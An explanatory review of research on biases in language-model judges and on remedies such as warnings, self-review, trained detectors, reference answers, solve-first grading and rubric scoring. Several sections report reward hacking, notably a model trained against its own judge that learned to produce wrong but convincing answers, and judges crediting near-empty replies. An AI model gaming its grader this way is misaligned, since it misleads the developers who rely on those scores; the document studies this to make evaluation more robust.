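A developer can change a judge's instructions by naming the cue to ignore, requiring reasons before the verdict, or having the judge review its first verdict for bias. These changes leave the answers intact, which is useful because some cues can't be hidden and hiding citations removes a way to check the answer. Similar warnings to people mostly made them more suspicious without making them better at telling correct information from incorrect information, and the same could happen with language-model judges.

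### Adding a cue to the worse answer

Most of these experiments start with two answers, one of which is known to be better. The judge compares them, then compares them again after the experimenters add a misleading cue, such as an invented citation, to the worse one.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, built a benchmark of this kind called JudgeBiasBench. It covers 12 cues and takes its gold labels from human preferences. For each cue, the judge compares the same pair before and after the change, and the main measure is the bias sensitivity rate:

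bias sensitivity rate = verdicts that were right before the cue and wrong after it ÷ verdicts that were right before it

The rate excludes pairs that the judge got wrong from the start, since the judge may simply have lacked the knowledge to decide. The rate was 35.2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 10.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

However, the rate counts only changes from right to wrong. Claude made 384 of these but also went from wrong to right on 291 pairs, so its accuracy fell by only about 2 points. GPT-3.5 Turbo's counts were 1,087 and 118, and its accuracy fell by about 22 points. Much of Claude's 10.2% may therefore be ordinary inconsistency, or cases where the cue made the worse answer look suspicious.

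### Reasons, a rubric and both orders

Soumik's *Judging the Judges* compared nine prompting strategies, including a minimal baseline, on five judges. On pairs that differed only in formatting, the share of verdicts for Markdown exceeded the share for plain prose by between 0.10 (GPT-4o) and 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro). The corresponding score for favoring the first answer was at most 0.04. Two people reviewed 30 of the Markdown pairs and preferred Markdown 57% of the time, while Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it 97% of the time, so readability probably explains little of that judge's preference.

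In the most successful strategy, the judge analyzed the answers step by step, scored them on a five-item rubric, and then did both again with the order of the answers swapped. The table shows agreement with human verdicts on 400 pairs from MT-Bench, a set of chat questions.

| Judge | Baseline | Step-by-step reasons | Reasons, rubric and both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 65.2% | 69.5% |
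| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 66.0% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 65.4% | 65.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.2% | 65.5% |

The paper's abstract reports that three gains remain significant after correction for 20 comparisons, but its discussion reports two. Its tables show that the count depends on the statistical test. Claude's and Gemini 2.5 Flash's gains from the combined strategy remain significant under both tests. Claude's gain from reasons alone remains significant under a regression (p = 0.0009) but not under a simpler paired test (p = 0.004).

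The larger problem is using agreement with MT-Bench's human verdicts as the outcome. The people who gave those verdicts may also have liked good formatting, so a judge could agree with them more often by sharing their bias. The combined strategy raised Claude's agreement by 11.5 points, but its preference for Markdown stayed about the same (0.68 before, 0.73 after). Some of the gain in agreement may come from Claude declaring fewer ties, which fell from 24% to 12% of its verdicts.

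Reasons alone weakened the preference for Markdown, from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But they also moved GPT-4o from neutrality about padding (−0.04) to a preference for padded answers (0.26). Unlike people who expect to defend a verdict, a language-model judge does not have to defend its verdict to an audience. But because it writes one token at a time, an analysis that comes before the verdict can change the verdict. That analysis is a poor record of what influenced the judge because it can omit the cue entirely, as Marioriyad and colleagues found with source labels.

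Soumik also used 200 pairs from LLMBar, where one answer is clearly better and the other has superficial appeal. Asking for reasons raised Claude's accuracy from 74% to 87% but did not significantly change the other four judges' accuracy. Asking in both orders lowered every judge's accuracy, by as much as 11 points for GPT-4o, because verdicts that differed between the two orders became ties, which never count as correct on these pairs.

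### A warning compared with self-review

Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, tested seven cues on three judges, with 500 examples per cue. For the citation test, they took questions that invite false answers and had a language model add invented studies and scholarly jargon to the wrong answer. The standard prompt already told the judge to focus on factual correctness and avoid bias. The warning also described how academic references can sway a judge, said that fake ones don't make an answer correct, and told the judge not to penalize answers without references.

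In self-review, the judge first gave a verdict under the standard prompt. In a second request, it critiqued that verdict for bias from the cue, and in a third, it decided again with the critique included in the prompt.

| Accuracy with invented citations | Standard prompt | Warning | Self-review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 82.8% | 82.4% |
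| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% |

Claude made 106 errors under the standard prompt. The warning fixed 62 of them and, judging from the accuracy figures, introduced three new ones. Self-review fixed 28 and introduced none.

Self-review fixed fewer errors than warnings did because the critique focuses on why the judge chose an answer rather than on whether the answer is true. A warning comes before the judge has a verdict to explain. In one self-review case, the question was what link Andrew Wakefield's paper on autism had confirmed, and Claude chose the answer that cited the paper as documenting a link with vaccination. In its critique, Claude recognized that the paper was fraudulent and had confirmed nothing, but concluded that the verdict was unbiased because the chosen answer addressed the question more directly. The prompt encouraged this by telling the critic to report bias only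 on clear, specific evidence and to treat ambiguous cases as unbiased.

Self-review worked better with other cues, and it outperformed the standard prompt in 20 of the 21 combinations of judge and cue. When the wrong answer was much longer than the correct one, self-review raised Gemma's accuracy from 76.4% to 91.6%, while a warning lowered it to 75.4%. Claude's reviews were about equally useful when the prompt attributed the verdict to another model, so their limited benefit doesn't seem to come from a bias toward its own verdicts.

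Naming the cue mattered more than Yin and colleagues suggest. They describe a review for "any systematic bias" as nearly as effective as one for a specific bias. But when the cue was citations, the general review raised Claude's accuracy only to 80.8%, a gain about a third as large as the specific review's. Giving the critic a list of all seven biases produced the full gain, which is useful for a developer who doesn't know which cue to expect.

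### Resistance or blanket suspicion

The invented citations were always on the wrong answer. A judge that rejected every answer with a citation would have scored 100%, so the results don't show whether the warning led judges to ignore citations or to count them against an answer. The warning's instruction to ignore references makes the first more likely, but the experimenters didn't check whether the judges followed it. They also rewrote the correct answers to sound casual or unsure and give no accuracy for the original pairs, so the results don't show how much the citations themselves lowered accuracy without the warning.

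The missing control is to run the same pairs with the citation on the wrong answer, on neither answer and on the correct one, with and without the warning. An invented judge shows what to look for:

| Invented judge | Citation on wrong answer | No citation | Citation on correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 60% | 80% | 95% |
| Warning makes it ignore citations | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Warning makes it distrust citations | 95% | 80% | 60% |

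An experimenter who saw only the first column would pick the distrustful judge. If a developer then trained a model against that judge, the model would learn to leave out its sources.

This worry is realistic because Lukassen and colleagues' typed decision models already behaved like the last row. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, also found cues that backfired even though the judges had not been warned. When they added a claim of authority to wrong answers, five judges' average accuracy on chemistry questions fell from 55% to 39%, but on one set of human preference pairs it rose from 66% to 74%. They suggest that the claim prompted a more careful check, but simple distrust of the claim would produce the same numbers.

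Telling a judge to be strict does not necessarily make it more resistant to presentation cues either. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, a strict scoring prompt lowered average scores from about 8.5 to 5.5 out of 10, but the judges still responded to the cues in much the same way.

Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, came closest to running the control. They wrote five prompts, ranging from a plain request for a preference to a strict rule that requires ties, and included pairs in which the cited answer was correct. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Flash stayed at or above 93% accuracy when one answer was right and the other wrong. This is good evidence that the prompts did not make the judges distrust citations so much that they chose obviously wrong answers. It is weaker evidence about difficult questions, where a judge has more reason to rely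 on cues.

The stricter prompts had a different drawback. In another test, both answers reached the correct conclusion, but the one with citations left out a step in the argument. Claude chose the more complete answer every time under the plain prompt, 71.5% of the time when told to put correctness first, and 11% of the time under the strictest prompt. Nearly all the other verdicts were ties. A tie is defensible if the developer only wants to know whether the conclusion is correct, but it hides a real difference in the reasoning. Because the answer with citations was always the worse one, this test can't rule out mild distrust of citations.

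Zhao and colleagues recovered the lost distinctions by splitting grading into two requests. The first turns each answer into a plain record of its conclusion, supporting steps and missing support, and the second compares the records. Judges then chose the more complete answer at least 96.5% of the time. However, the first request includes part of the grading, since it requires identifying what is missing.

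### Judges and detectors trained to resist cues

Zhou and colleagues also trained judges to rely less on the cues. They had GPT-4o write extra wrong answers that displayed a cue prominently, then rewarded the judge for preferring the correct answer. Qwen2.5-7B's bias sensitivity rate fell from 26.9% to 10.8% after this training, and to 20.7% after similar training without the added cues. For a reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B, the rate was 31.2% after ordinary training and 9.3% after training with the cues and a modified objective.

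The accuracy figures suggest that the judges learned more than to ignore the cues:

| Judge | Accuracy without the cue | Accuracy with the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before training | 71.8% | 61.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained with cues | 72.1% | 77.4% |
| Llama reward model, ordinary training | 79.8% | 60.0% |
| Llama reward model, trained with cues | 77.2% | 83.7% |

A judge that ignored the cues would score about the same in both columns. The trained judges did better when the cue was present, as expected if they had learned that a cue marks the wrong answer. The other judges did worse on the altered pairs, so those pairs weren't simply easier. The training and test sets also covered the same kinds of cue. On JudgeBench, a set of hard questions with objectively correct answers, both trained judges scored about 4 points below their counterparts trained without the cues.

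A developer who can't retrain a commercial judge can add a separate bias detector. Yang, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge*, trained one on 1,670 written analyses of biased and unbiased verdicts, covering length, order, majority opinion and emotional tone. The detector takes in the question, the answers and the verdict. If it reports bias, the judge receives its analysis and decides again. The cycle repeats until the detector finds no bias or the process reaches a limit.

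In the length test, the detector raised Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy from 56.2% to 94.0%, while a warning raised it only to 57.6%. But the correct answer in that test was a bare number, about 2 tokens long, and the wrong one was a worked solution of about 139 tokens, so always choosing the shorter answer would have been enough to score well. A version of the detector trained on yes-or-no labels, without the written analyses, learned this shortcut.

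The detector transferred poorly to new cues. Yin and colleagues tested its 8-billion-parameter version on invented citations, confident wording and polished formatting, none of which had been in its training. It helped all three judges with citations, though less than a warning did. It made all three worse with formatting, and with confident wording it made two worse and left Claude unchanged. These losses were small (1 to 2.6 points), but self-review improved all three judges on all three cues. The detector also did poorly on answer order, even though it had been trained on that cue. Gemma gave the same verdict in both orders 83.7% of the time without the detector and 60.4% with it.

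Some detectors use the judge's internal activations, the numbers a model computes while processing text. *Inside the Unfair Judge* tested one that predicted which altered answers would lose at least a point. On three sets of questions not used in training, it achieved an AUC of 0.82, compared with 0.63 for a language model that saw only the text. The cues were of the same kinds as in training, so the result doesn't show whether such a detector would recognize new kinds of cue.

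### Added calls per verdict

| Remedy | Calls added to a single verdict |
|---|---|
| Warning | None |
| Step-by-step reasons | None, but a longer output |
| Reasons, rubric and both orders | 1 |
| Plain records, then comparison | 1 |
| Self-review | 2 |
| Separate trained detector | 1, or at least 2 if it reports bias |
| Judge trained to resist cues | None after training |

The number of calls can be a misleading guide to cost, because some calls produce far more text than others. Yang and colleagues' detector generated about 470 tokens per example, took 6.6 seconds, and cost about $2.40 per thousand examples. Zhao and colleagues' two-step method added only one call but used roughly four times as many tokens as a single verdict, and cost $18.60 to $21.60 per thousand comparisons at GPT-5.5's prices.

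## Tests that give judges a reference answer or make them solve the problem first

A judge that can't tell which answer is right can only go by how plausible each one looks, and a warning about citations or length doesn't help with that. *From Calculation to Adjudication* found that judges grading math tended to favor stronger models' answers even when those were wrong. Features as simple as parts of speech predicted the judges' behavior 70 to 75% of the time. To give the judge a better basis for grading, a developer can supply a solution to compare the answers with or make the judge work out its own.

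### The two procedures

*Reference-guided grading* relies on a trusted solution:

1. A person writes a solution to the question, or checks one that a model wrote.
2. The developer puts the question, this reference and the answer into the judge's prompt, usually with a statement that the reference is correct.
3. The judge compares the two, lists any mistakes and gives a verdict.

*Solve-first grading* needs no outside solution:

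1. The judge receives only the question and writes its own solution.
2. The developer saves that solution, so the judge can't revise it later.
3. In a second request, the judge receives the saved solution and the answer, and decides whether they agree.

Having judges solve the problem first resembles asking human raters to commit to a verdict before they see AI advice. A common shortcut uses one prompt that shows the judge the answer to be graded but tells it to solve the problem independently before grading. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) includes such a prompt, which also supplies a reference answer. The shortcut saves a request, but the judge solves the problem after reading the answer it is supposed to ignore.

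Giving judges a reference answer or making them solve the problem first should reduce the effect of presentation on their judgments, because polish doesn't change whether a final answer matches a solution. However, the experiments below rarely vary presentation alone.

### MT-Bench's math test

In an early test by Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, 2023), GPT-4 compared two weak models' answers to ten math questions. It judged each pair of answers in both orders, which gave 20 verdicts. A verdict counted as a failure if GPT-4 called an incorrect answer correct.

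| Prompt | Failures |
|---|---|
| Default | 14 of 20 |
| Solve the problem, then grade, in one prompt | 6 of 20 |
| Grade with a solution from a separate request | 3 of 20 |

Zheng and colleagues call the last method reference-guided, but GPT-4 wrote the reference itself, so the test measures the effect of solving the problem first. GPT-4 misgraded an elementary problem that it could solve when asked separately. With the one-prompt version, it often made exactly the same mistake as the answer it was grading. The test used only ten questions and did not count correct answers that GPT-4 rejected.

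### When the judge can't answer the question

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, checked the GPT-4 references supplied with MT-Bench's 40 math and reasoning questions and found 15 of them wrong or inconsistent. One gave the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3) as 0 instead of 3, wrongly stating that the points lie on a line.

They corrected these references and added 160 business and finance questions with solutions by experts. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three people graded each answer. Five of the models then acted as judges. The table covers three of these judges on pairs with one correct and one incorrect answer. It shows their agreement with the human verdicts as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. If the correct answer comes first in half the pairs, a kappa of 0.30 means 65% accuracy.

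| Judge | Its own answer to the question | No reference | Own solution as reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Correct | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | Incorrect | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Correct | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Incorrect | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Correct | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Incorrect | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

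Giving a judge its own solution helped on questions it could answer and, if anything, hurt on the rest. Human-written references helped on both kinds of question, especially those the judge could not answer. When the judges graded answers one at a time, the small Qwen model with human references agreed with people more than GPT-4o with its own solutions (0.63 against 0.52).

These figures probably overstate the benefit of the human references. The human graders had the same references and instructions to treat them as correct, so any mistake in a reference would have misled both the graders and a judge that used it. Experts had checked each business and finance reference at least twice, which limits the problem.

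GPT-4o's solutions worked about as well as human-written references once people had confirmed that they were correct. Wrong references made judges reject many correct answers, and could be worse than having no reference. Unrelated references did not have this effect, presumably because judges could tell they were irrelevant. Krumdick and colleagues also warn that a judge favors its own answers more when the reference is its own solution than when it has no reference.

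### JudgeBench

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) built *JudgeBench*, a harder test made from exam questions, logic puzzles, and math and programming problems. They had GPT-4o answer each question several times and kept the questions it got right on some attempts and wrong on others. This produced 350 pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. Because the same model wrote both answers, the judge gets little help from style.

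Each judge saw every pair of answers in both orders, with a single prompt asking it to solve the problem first and then judge the answers. The researchers also asked four of the models to solve the problems without seeing any answers.

| Model | Problems solved | Pairs judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.6% | 56.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.6% | 64.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.7% | 56.9% |
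| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.3% | 47.1% |

Tan and colleagues are too harsh in describing GPT-4o as barely better than guessing. They counted contradictory verdicts in the two orders as wrong, so a judge that guessed independently in each order would score 25% rather than 50%.

Although the averages are similar, the results also differ by subject. Claude solved 88% of the programming problems but judged only 64% of the programming pairs correctly, while GPT-4o solved 59% of the math problems and judged 75% of the math pairs correctly. Models trained to reason at length did much better, with o3-mini reaching 80.9% at its highest setting. These scores date from early 2025 and are weak evidence about current judges, but newer studies have also found the link between solving and judging.

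### Committing to a solution under optimization

Most remedies in earlier sections were tested only on a fixed set of answers. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a model to produce answers that the judge would accept. Qwen3-4B answered grade-school math problems, judged its own answers without a reference, and learned to prefer the kind of answer it had accepted. The answer format suppressed reasoning, which kept accuracy low. The judge's acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%.

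Surface cues don't explain the increase. The wrong answers that the judge accepted after training were shorter on average than those it had accepted before, and they were cleanly laid out but had arithmetic errors. A panel of judges from three model families still accepted 55% of the wrong answers, even though acceptance required all of them to agree.

When a prompt told the judge to recompute the solution and compare, false acceptance was still 71.9%. Requiring the judge to commit to its own answer first reduced false acceptance to 1.2%, even though it could still see the answer it was judging. With that answer hidden, discrimination reached 96 points. Zhou then used verdicts from independent solving as the training reward, and false acceptance stayed at zero throughout training.

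That is unusually strong evidence for a remedy, but the conditions were favorable. The problems had short numerical answers, and the judge could solve about 93% of the ones the trained model got wrong. If a judge accepts only answers that exactly match its own, it can accept a wrong answer only when it independently makes the same mistake. Its false acceptance rate therefore can't exceed its own error rate on those problems, though that error rate would be higher on harder problems.

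In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026), a judge's scores guided the improvement of a population of candidate solutions. On one task, the judge's own solution was correct, and poor solutions no longer received high scores. On another, the judge's solution wrongly accepted badly formed time durations, so it scored 0.667 on the hidden checks. The candidates' correctness settled at exactly that score in one run and ended higher in the other.

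### A worked example

Suppose a judge solves 70% of problems and trusts its own solution completely. The error rates follow from five assumptions:

- Every question has one correct answer, and the judge always recognizes whether two answers match.
- The judge solves the question without seeing the model's answer and accepts that answer only if it matches.
- The judge is equally likely to solve a question whether the model got it right or wrong.
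- When both are wrong, they give the same wrong answer 20% of the time.
- The model answers 500 of 1,000 questions correctly.

*Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) makes a similar independence assumption in its model of judges without references and limits that model to questions with a single answer.

The judge fails to solve 150 of the 500 questions that the model got right, and rejects those correct answers. It also fails to solve 150 of the 500 that the model got wrong, and on 30 of these it makes the same mistake as the model and accepts the wrong answer. The model's published accuracy is therefore 38% instead of 50%.

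The third and fourth assumptions are the least likely to hold. Two models trained on similar text may share far more than 20% of their mistakes, and they probably find the same questions hard. Suppose half the questions are easy for both and half are hard. The judge solves 95% of the easy questions and 45% of the hard ones, while the model solves 90% and 10%. Their overall accuracy is unchanged.

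| Assumptions | Correct answers rejected | False acceptance | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| As listed | 30% | 6% | 64 points |
| Same wrong answer 80% of the time | 30% | 24% | 46 points |
| Same questions are hard for both | 10% | 10% | 80 points |
| Both changes | 10% | 40% | 50 points |

Training against this judge rewards the model for reproducing the judge's solution, even when that solution is wrong. A model that always reproduced it would score 100% but be right 70% of the time.

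### Bad references and bad comparisons

If the reference were correct and the judge matched answers to it perfectly, both error rates in the example would be zero. In practice, references contain mistakes and judges are bad at comparing answers with them.

*LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) gave judges deliberately false solutions to physics questions. Every judge's marks were further from the human marks with a false solution than with none, and some correct student answers received almost no credit. The false solutions affected the ranking of answers less than the marks themselves. Claude's rank correlation with human marks was 0.885 with a correct solution and 0.719 with a false one.

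*Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found the opposite failure. When the experimenters replaced the name in a reference with an incorrect one, judges often disregarded the reference in favor of what they had learned in training, and common changes to the prompt didn't prevent this. The findings may conflict because judges rely more on familiar facts than on their own solutions to physics problems. Disregarding a reference is useful when it is wrong, as Krumdick and colleagues saw in a few cases, but the same habit could lead a judge to reject a correct reference about something that changed after its training.

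Correct answers can also differ from the reference in form. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) notes that references can miss answers that are less specific or that give only some of several valid items. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), people checked a judge's verdicts on legal questions that had official answers. The reported figures imply that the judge accepted about 3% of the wrong answers and rejected 15% of the correct ones, including some that were consistent with the official answer but less detailed. In a hand check of math verdicts reported in *Synthetic Data Generation & Multi-Step RL for Reasoning & Tool Use* (2025), units of measurement caused every error. Gemma 2 27B was too lenient about units, with a false acceptance rate of 15%, while GPT-4o was too strict and rejected 10% of correct answers. The form of an answer also causes problems for programs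 that do exact checks. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), a program failed to extract an answer from about 98% of one small model's replies to a set of science questions.

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that judges sometimes give credit to nearly empty replies even when they have the correct answer for comparison. Training judges on additional examples greatly reduced the problem. Developers should test such a judge on empty and meaningless replies before using it as a training reward.

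Knowing the final answer also doesn't settle how much credit a flawed derivation deserves. In *RealMath-Eval*, no judge matched the experts' exact score on more than 38% of student solutions. The best judge, Qwen 3.5 Plus, was off by at least two points on 26%. In the worst disagreements, judges most often gave partial credit for reasoning that the solutions didn't contain.

### The price of a reference

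Krumdick and colleagues' experts took about an hour to create each question and its solution, or roughly 160 hours for the business and finance set. An evaluation can reuse those solutions for every new model. Training typically needs many more questions, and creating 10,000 at the same rate would take one person about five years of full-time work. Having people check model-written solutions should take less time, although Krumdick and colleagues don't report how much. Solve-first grading adds one request per question, and the developer can reuse the judge's solution for every answer to that question.

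Expert labels remain necessary when the judge is no better than the model it grades. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that no method of correcting such a judge's bias with a small set of trusted labels can cut the number of labels needed by more than half.

Some questions have no reference answer at the time of grading, such as unsolved research problems and forecasts of events that haven't happened yet. Others, such as a request for a travel blog post, have many good answers, so a reference can only be an example. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) tested model-written examples for open-ended tasks and found that average agreement between 11 judges rose from 76.6% to 81.4%. But judges that see the same example may agree more simply because they all favor answers that resemble it.

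## Tests of grading by claim, rubric item and reasoning step

Many questions have no single reference answer, and long answers to them tend to mix true and false statements. A grader who gives one verdict on the whole answer has to weigh these against each other, and length or a confident tone can influence the verdict. A developer can instead have the grader judge each factual claim, rubric item or reasoning step separately, and have a program combine the verdicts by a fixed rule.

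Splitting an answer into parts should help because a claim like "the bridge opened in 1932" has almost no formatting or tone to sway a grader. But the rule for combining the verdicts can create a bias toward long or short answers even if every verdict is right. Few of the experiments below changed only an answer's presentation, so most of the evidence concerns accuracy or how answers change in training.

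### Combining the verdicts

For factual claims, the usual score is the share that the evidence supports. An answer with 20 claims, 15 of them supported, scores 75%.

A rubric gives each criterion a weight, which is negative if the criterion describes something the answer should avoid. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use this formula, ignoring the minus signs when adding up weights:

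score = (weights of desirable criteria met + weights of undesirable criteria avoided) ÷ sum of all weights

Suppose the question is how to treat a small burn, and the rubric has three criteria:

- tells the reader to cool the burn under running water (weight 5)
- says when to see a doctor (weight 3)
- recommends putting ice on the burn (weight −2)

An answer that recommends running water and then ice, and doesn't mention a doctor, scores 5 ÷ 10, or 50%. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), an open-source grading program, subtracts the penalties from the points earned and divides by only the positive weights, so the same answer gets (5 − 2) ÷ 8, or 37.5%. A stricter rule passes an answer only if it satisfies every criterion.

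| Answer | Mahmoud and colleagues' formula | Autorubric's formula | All criteria must pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water, when to see a doctor | 100% | 100% | Pass |
| Water and ice | 50% | 37.5% | Fail |
| Water, ice, when to see a doctor | 80% | 75% | Fail |
| Blank | 20% | 0% | Fail |

A blank answer earns 20% under the first formula because it doesn't recommend ice. Adding one sentence about doctors to an answer with bad advice raises its score by at least 30 points under both formulas. No rule in the table penalizes a false statement that the rubric's author didn't think of, such as a claim that butter speeds healing.

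### Factual claims

In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) asked language models for biographies of 183 people. Annotators split each biography into "atomic facts", short sentences with one piece of information each, and other annotators checked these against Wikipedia. ChatGPT's biographies averaged about 35 facts, and Wikipedia supported 58% of them. Grading whole sentences would have been too coarse, since 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. Pairs of annotators agreed on 88 to 96% of the facts, depending on which model had written them. The annotation cost $4 per biography.

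Min and colleagues also automated the procedure and estimated a model's average score with an error below 2%. An average can be that close even if many individual verdicts are wrong, because wrongly accepted facts offset wrongly rejected ones.

FActScore does not penalize omissions, as Min and colleagues acknowledge, so a biography with three safe facts can score higher than a full one. Facts later in a biography were also less accurate, so training a model on this score would encourage it to stop early.

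SAFE (Wei and colleagues, 2024) splits an answer into claims and runs a web search for each, instead of relying on Wikipedia or on the sources the answer cites. *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) compares SAFE with newer methods. VeriScore also splits answers into claims, and FastFact runs fewer searches by relying more on the model's built-in knowledge. The paper's own method, also called ElementCheck, checks simple sentences whole and splits only complicated ones. The table shows results with GPT-4o-mini, a cheap older model. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of a checker's accuracy on supported and on unsupported sentences, so guessing scores 50%.

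| Method | Model calls per answer | Searches per answer | Sentences that got a verdict | Balanced accuracy on those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 125 | 94 | 96% | 53.5% |
| VeriScore | 45 | 34 | 74% | 64.5% |
| FastFact | 23 | 5 | 44% | 59.1% |
| ElementCheck | 26 | 21 | 81% | 64.8% |

The call and search counts come from 380 answers averaging 465 words, and the other columns average results from those answers and two scientific test sets. SAFE made about five times as many calls as ElementCheck, but its balanced accuracy of 53.5% (a discrimination of 7 points) means it could barely tell supported sentences from unsupported ones. ElementCheck with a larger model, Qwen3-235B, had the best result, 70.4% (a discrimination of 41 points). On the 2,468 sentences that VeriScore, FastFact and ElementCheck all covered, VeriScore and ElementCheck both scored about 74%, so part of the differences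 in the table comes from which sentences each method skipped.

The checkers' main fault was accepting too much. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini check each sentence once against ten search results, it accepted 84% of the unsupported sentences (including those for which the evidence was inconclusive). With twenty results, it accepted 89%. Adding a second search aimed at the uncertain parts lowered false acceptance to 48% but raised the share of supported sentences it rejected from 5% to 11%.

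Speed is easier to improve. *VeriFastScore* (2025) cut the time for extracting and checking an answer's claims from 83.0 to 9.5 seconds by no longer working sentence by sentence.

Wang and colleagues partly blame bad splitting, which can change a claim's meaning or remove context it needs. Two manual checks found fewer problems. In *VetScore* (2026), 11 of 120 passages about animal health had splitting errors, mostly minor, and correcting them hardly changed the scores. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), only one of 410 extracted claims misstated the original answer, and 13 made no sense without their context.

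Even perfect splitting loses the connections between claims. In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) had a model rewrite summaries of books and television episodes with the same events in a false order. In one example, a man is violent before his partner leaves him and goes out with someone else. Putting the outing first makes it seem to have provoked the violence, though each event is still true. FActScore, using GPT-4o-mini, distinguished true summaries from reordered ones no better than chance (AUC 0.50). The same model did better when it read the whole summary at once (0.64). Zheng and colleagues improved on the claim-by-claim methods by checking the order of events as a separate item.

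### Rubrics and answer length

Autorubric sends a separate request for each judge and criterion, to keep a judge's assessment of one quality from affecting its verdict on another. On a set of research questions with an average of 14.3 criteria each, each judge needs about 14 requests per answer. The extra requests may not be worthwhile. When Mahmoud and colleagues graded medical answers one criterion at a time instead of all together, agreement with experts changed by less than 1.5 points.

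Grading one criterion at a time is still hard. Rao and Callison-Burch had Gemini 3 Flash decide whether students' chemistry answers met each of 27 criteria. It agreed with the human graders on 78.0% of 819 decisions, and on 80.7% after seeing five graded examples. An older and much smaller model trained specifically for this task had reached 86.8%. In another test using invented chatbot conversations, Gemini recognized 70% of the replies labeled too short but only 14% of those labeled too long. A developer who adds "is not too long" to a rubric therefore can't assume the judge will detect replies that are too long.

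In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had six model configurations answer 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese exams and grade one another's answers with a rubric. Within a question, longer answers tended to score higher, with a typical rank correlation between length and score of 0.60 to 0.74, depending on the judge. This pattern did not appear when comparing writers' averages. Claude Sonnet 5's answers were 2.3 times as long as those of GPT-5.6 Luna, but their average scores were nearly equal (0.875 and 0.868 of full marks).

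Lin's explanation is that a longer answer to a given question usually covers more of the rubric, but a model that tends to write more doesn't cover more than one that writes less. This is plausible, and a good reason not to treat a correlation between length and score as bias. But the comparison across writers involves only two model families, and no person graded the answers. If Sonnet's content was slightly worse, a bonus for length could have made up the difference in its scores.

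The criteria themselves seem to have added little to judges' reliability, the share of the variation in scores that came from real differences between answers. On 12 of the questions, Lin removed the criteria and kept the official answer where one existed, and reliability barely changed (0.880 with the full rubric, 0.888 without the criteria). When Lin removed the official answers too, reliability fell to 0.628 and the judges became more generous. For exam questions like these, much of a rubric's benefit may come from the reference answer.

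### The contents of a checklist

Open-ended reports have no answer key, so the checklist matters more. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) invented cloud-computing setups for 12 companies, planted security problems in them, and wrote 72 inspection reports. Of these, 24 were correct and 48 each had one flaw, such as missing a problem or making one up. The judge could see a full inventory of each setup.

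Without a checklist, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed every report that had missed a planted problem. Claude Haiku 5.5 passed 83.3% of them and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 75.0%. The prompt hadn't asked the models to check that the reports were complete.

Six hand-written yes-or-no checks per setup fixed this. With these checks, Sonnet caught every flaw and still passed about 96% of the correct reports. With twelve checks written by Opus, it also caught every flaw but passed only 4% of the correct reports. Opus's checks required things that were not part of the task, such as a recommendation to disable anonymous access. Using a different judge changed these figures by only a few points.

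The perfect catch rate overstates how well hand-written checks work, because their author knew which flaws had been planted. With only two of the six checks, the judge caught 52% of the flaws, so a judge using a checklist will miss problems that its author overlooked.

Reports had to pass every check, so longer lists tend to fail more correct reports. If each of ten checks wrongly fails 5% of correct reports and the errors are independent, only about 60% of correct reports pass (0.95^10). For another set of generated checks, three rounds of rewording did not raise the share of correct reports that passed, but allowing one failed check per report raised it from 5.6% to 69.4%.

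Asgari and colleagues repeated the test on two datasets with human labels, using general checks that Opus wrote once for each dataset. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Material and method | Correct outputs passed | Wrong outputs caught | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, free-form verdict | 91.1% | 76.0% | 67 points |
| Summaries, ten checks | 76.7% | 83.6% | 60 points |
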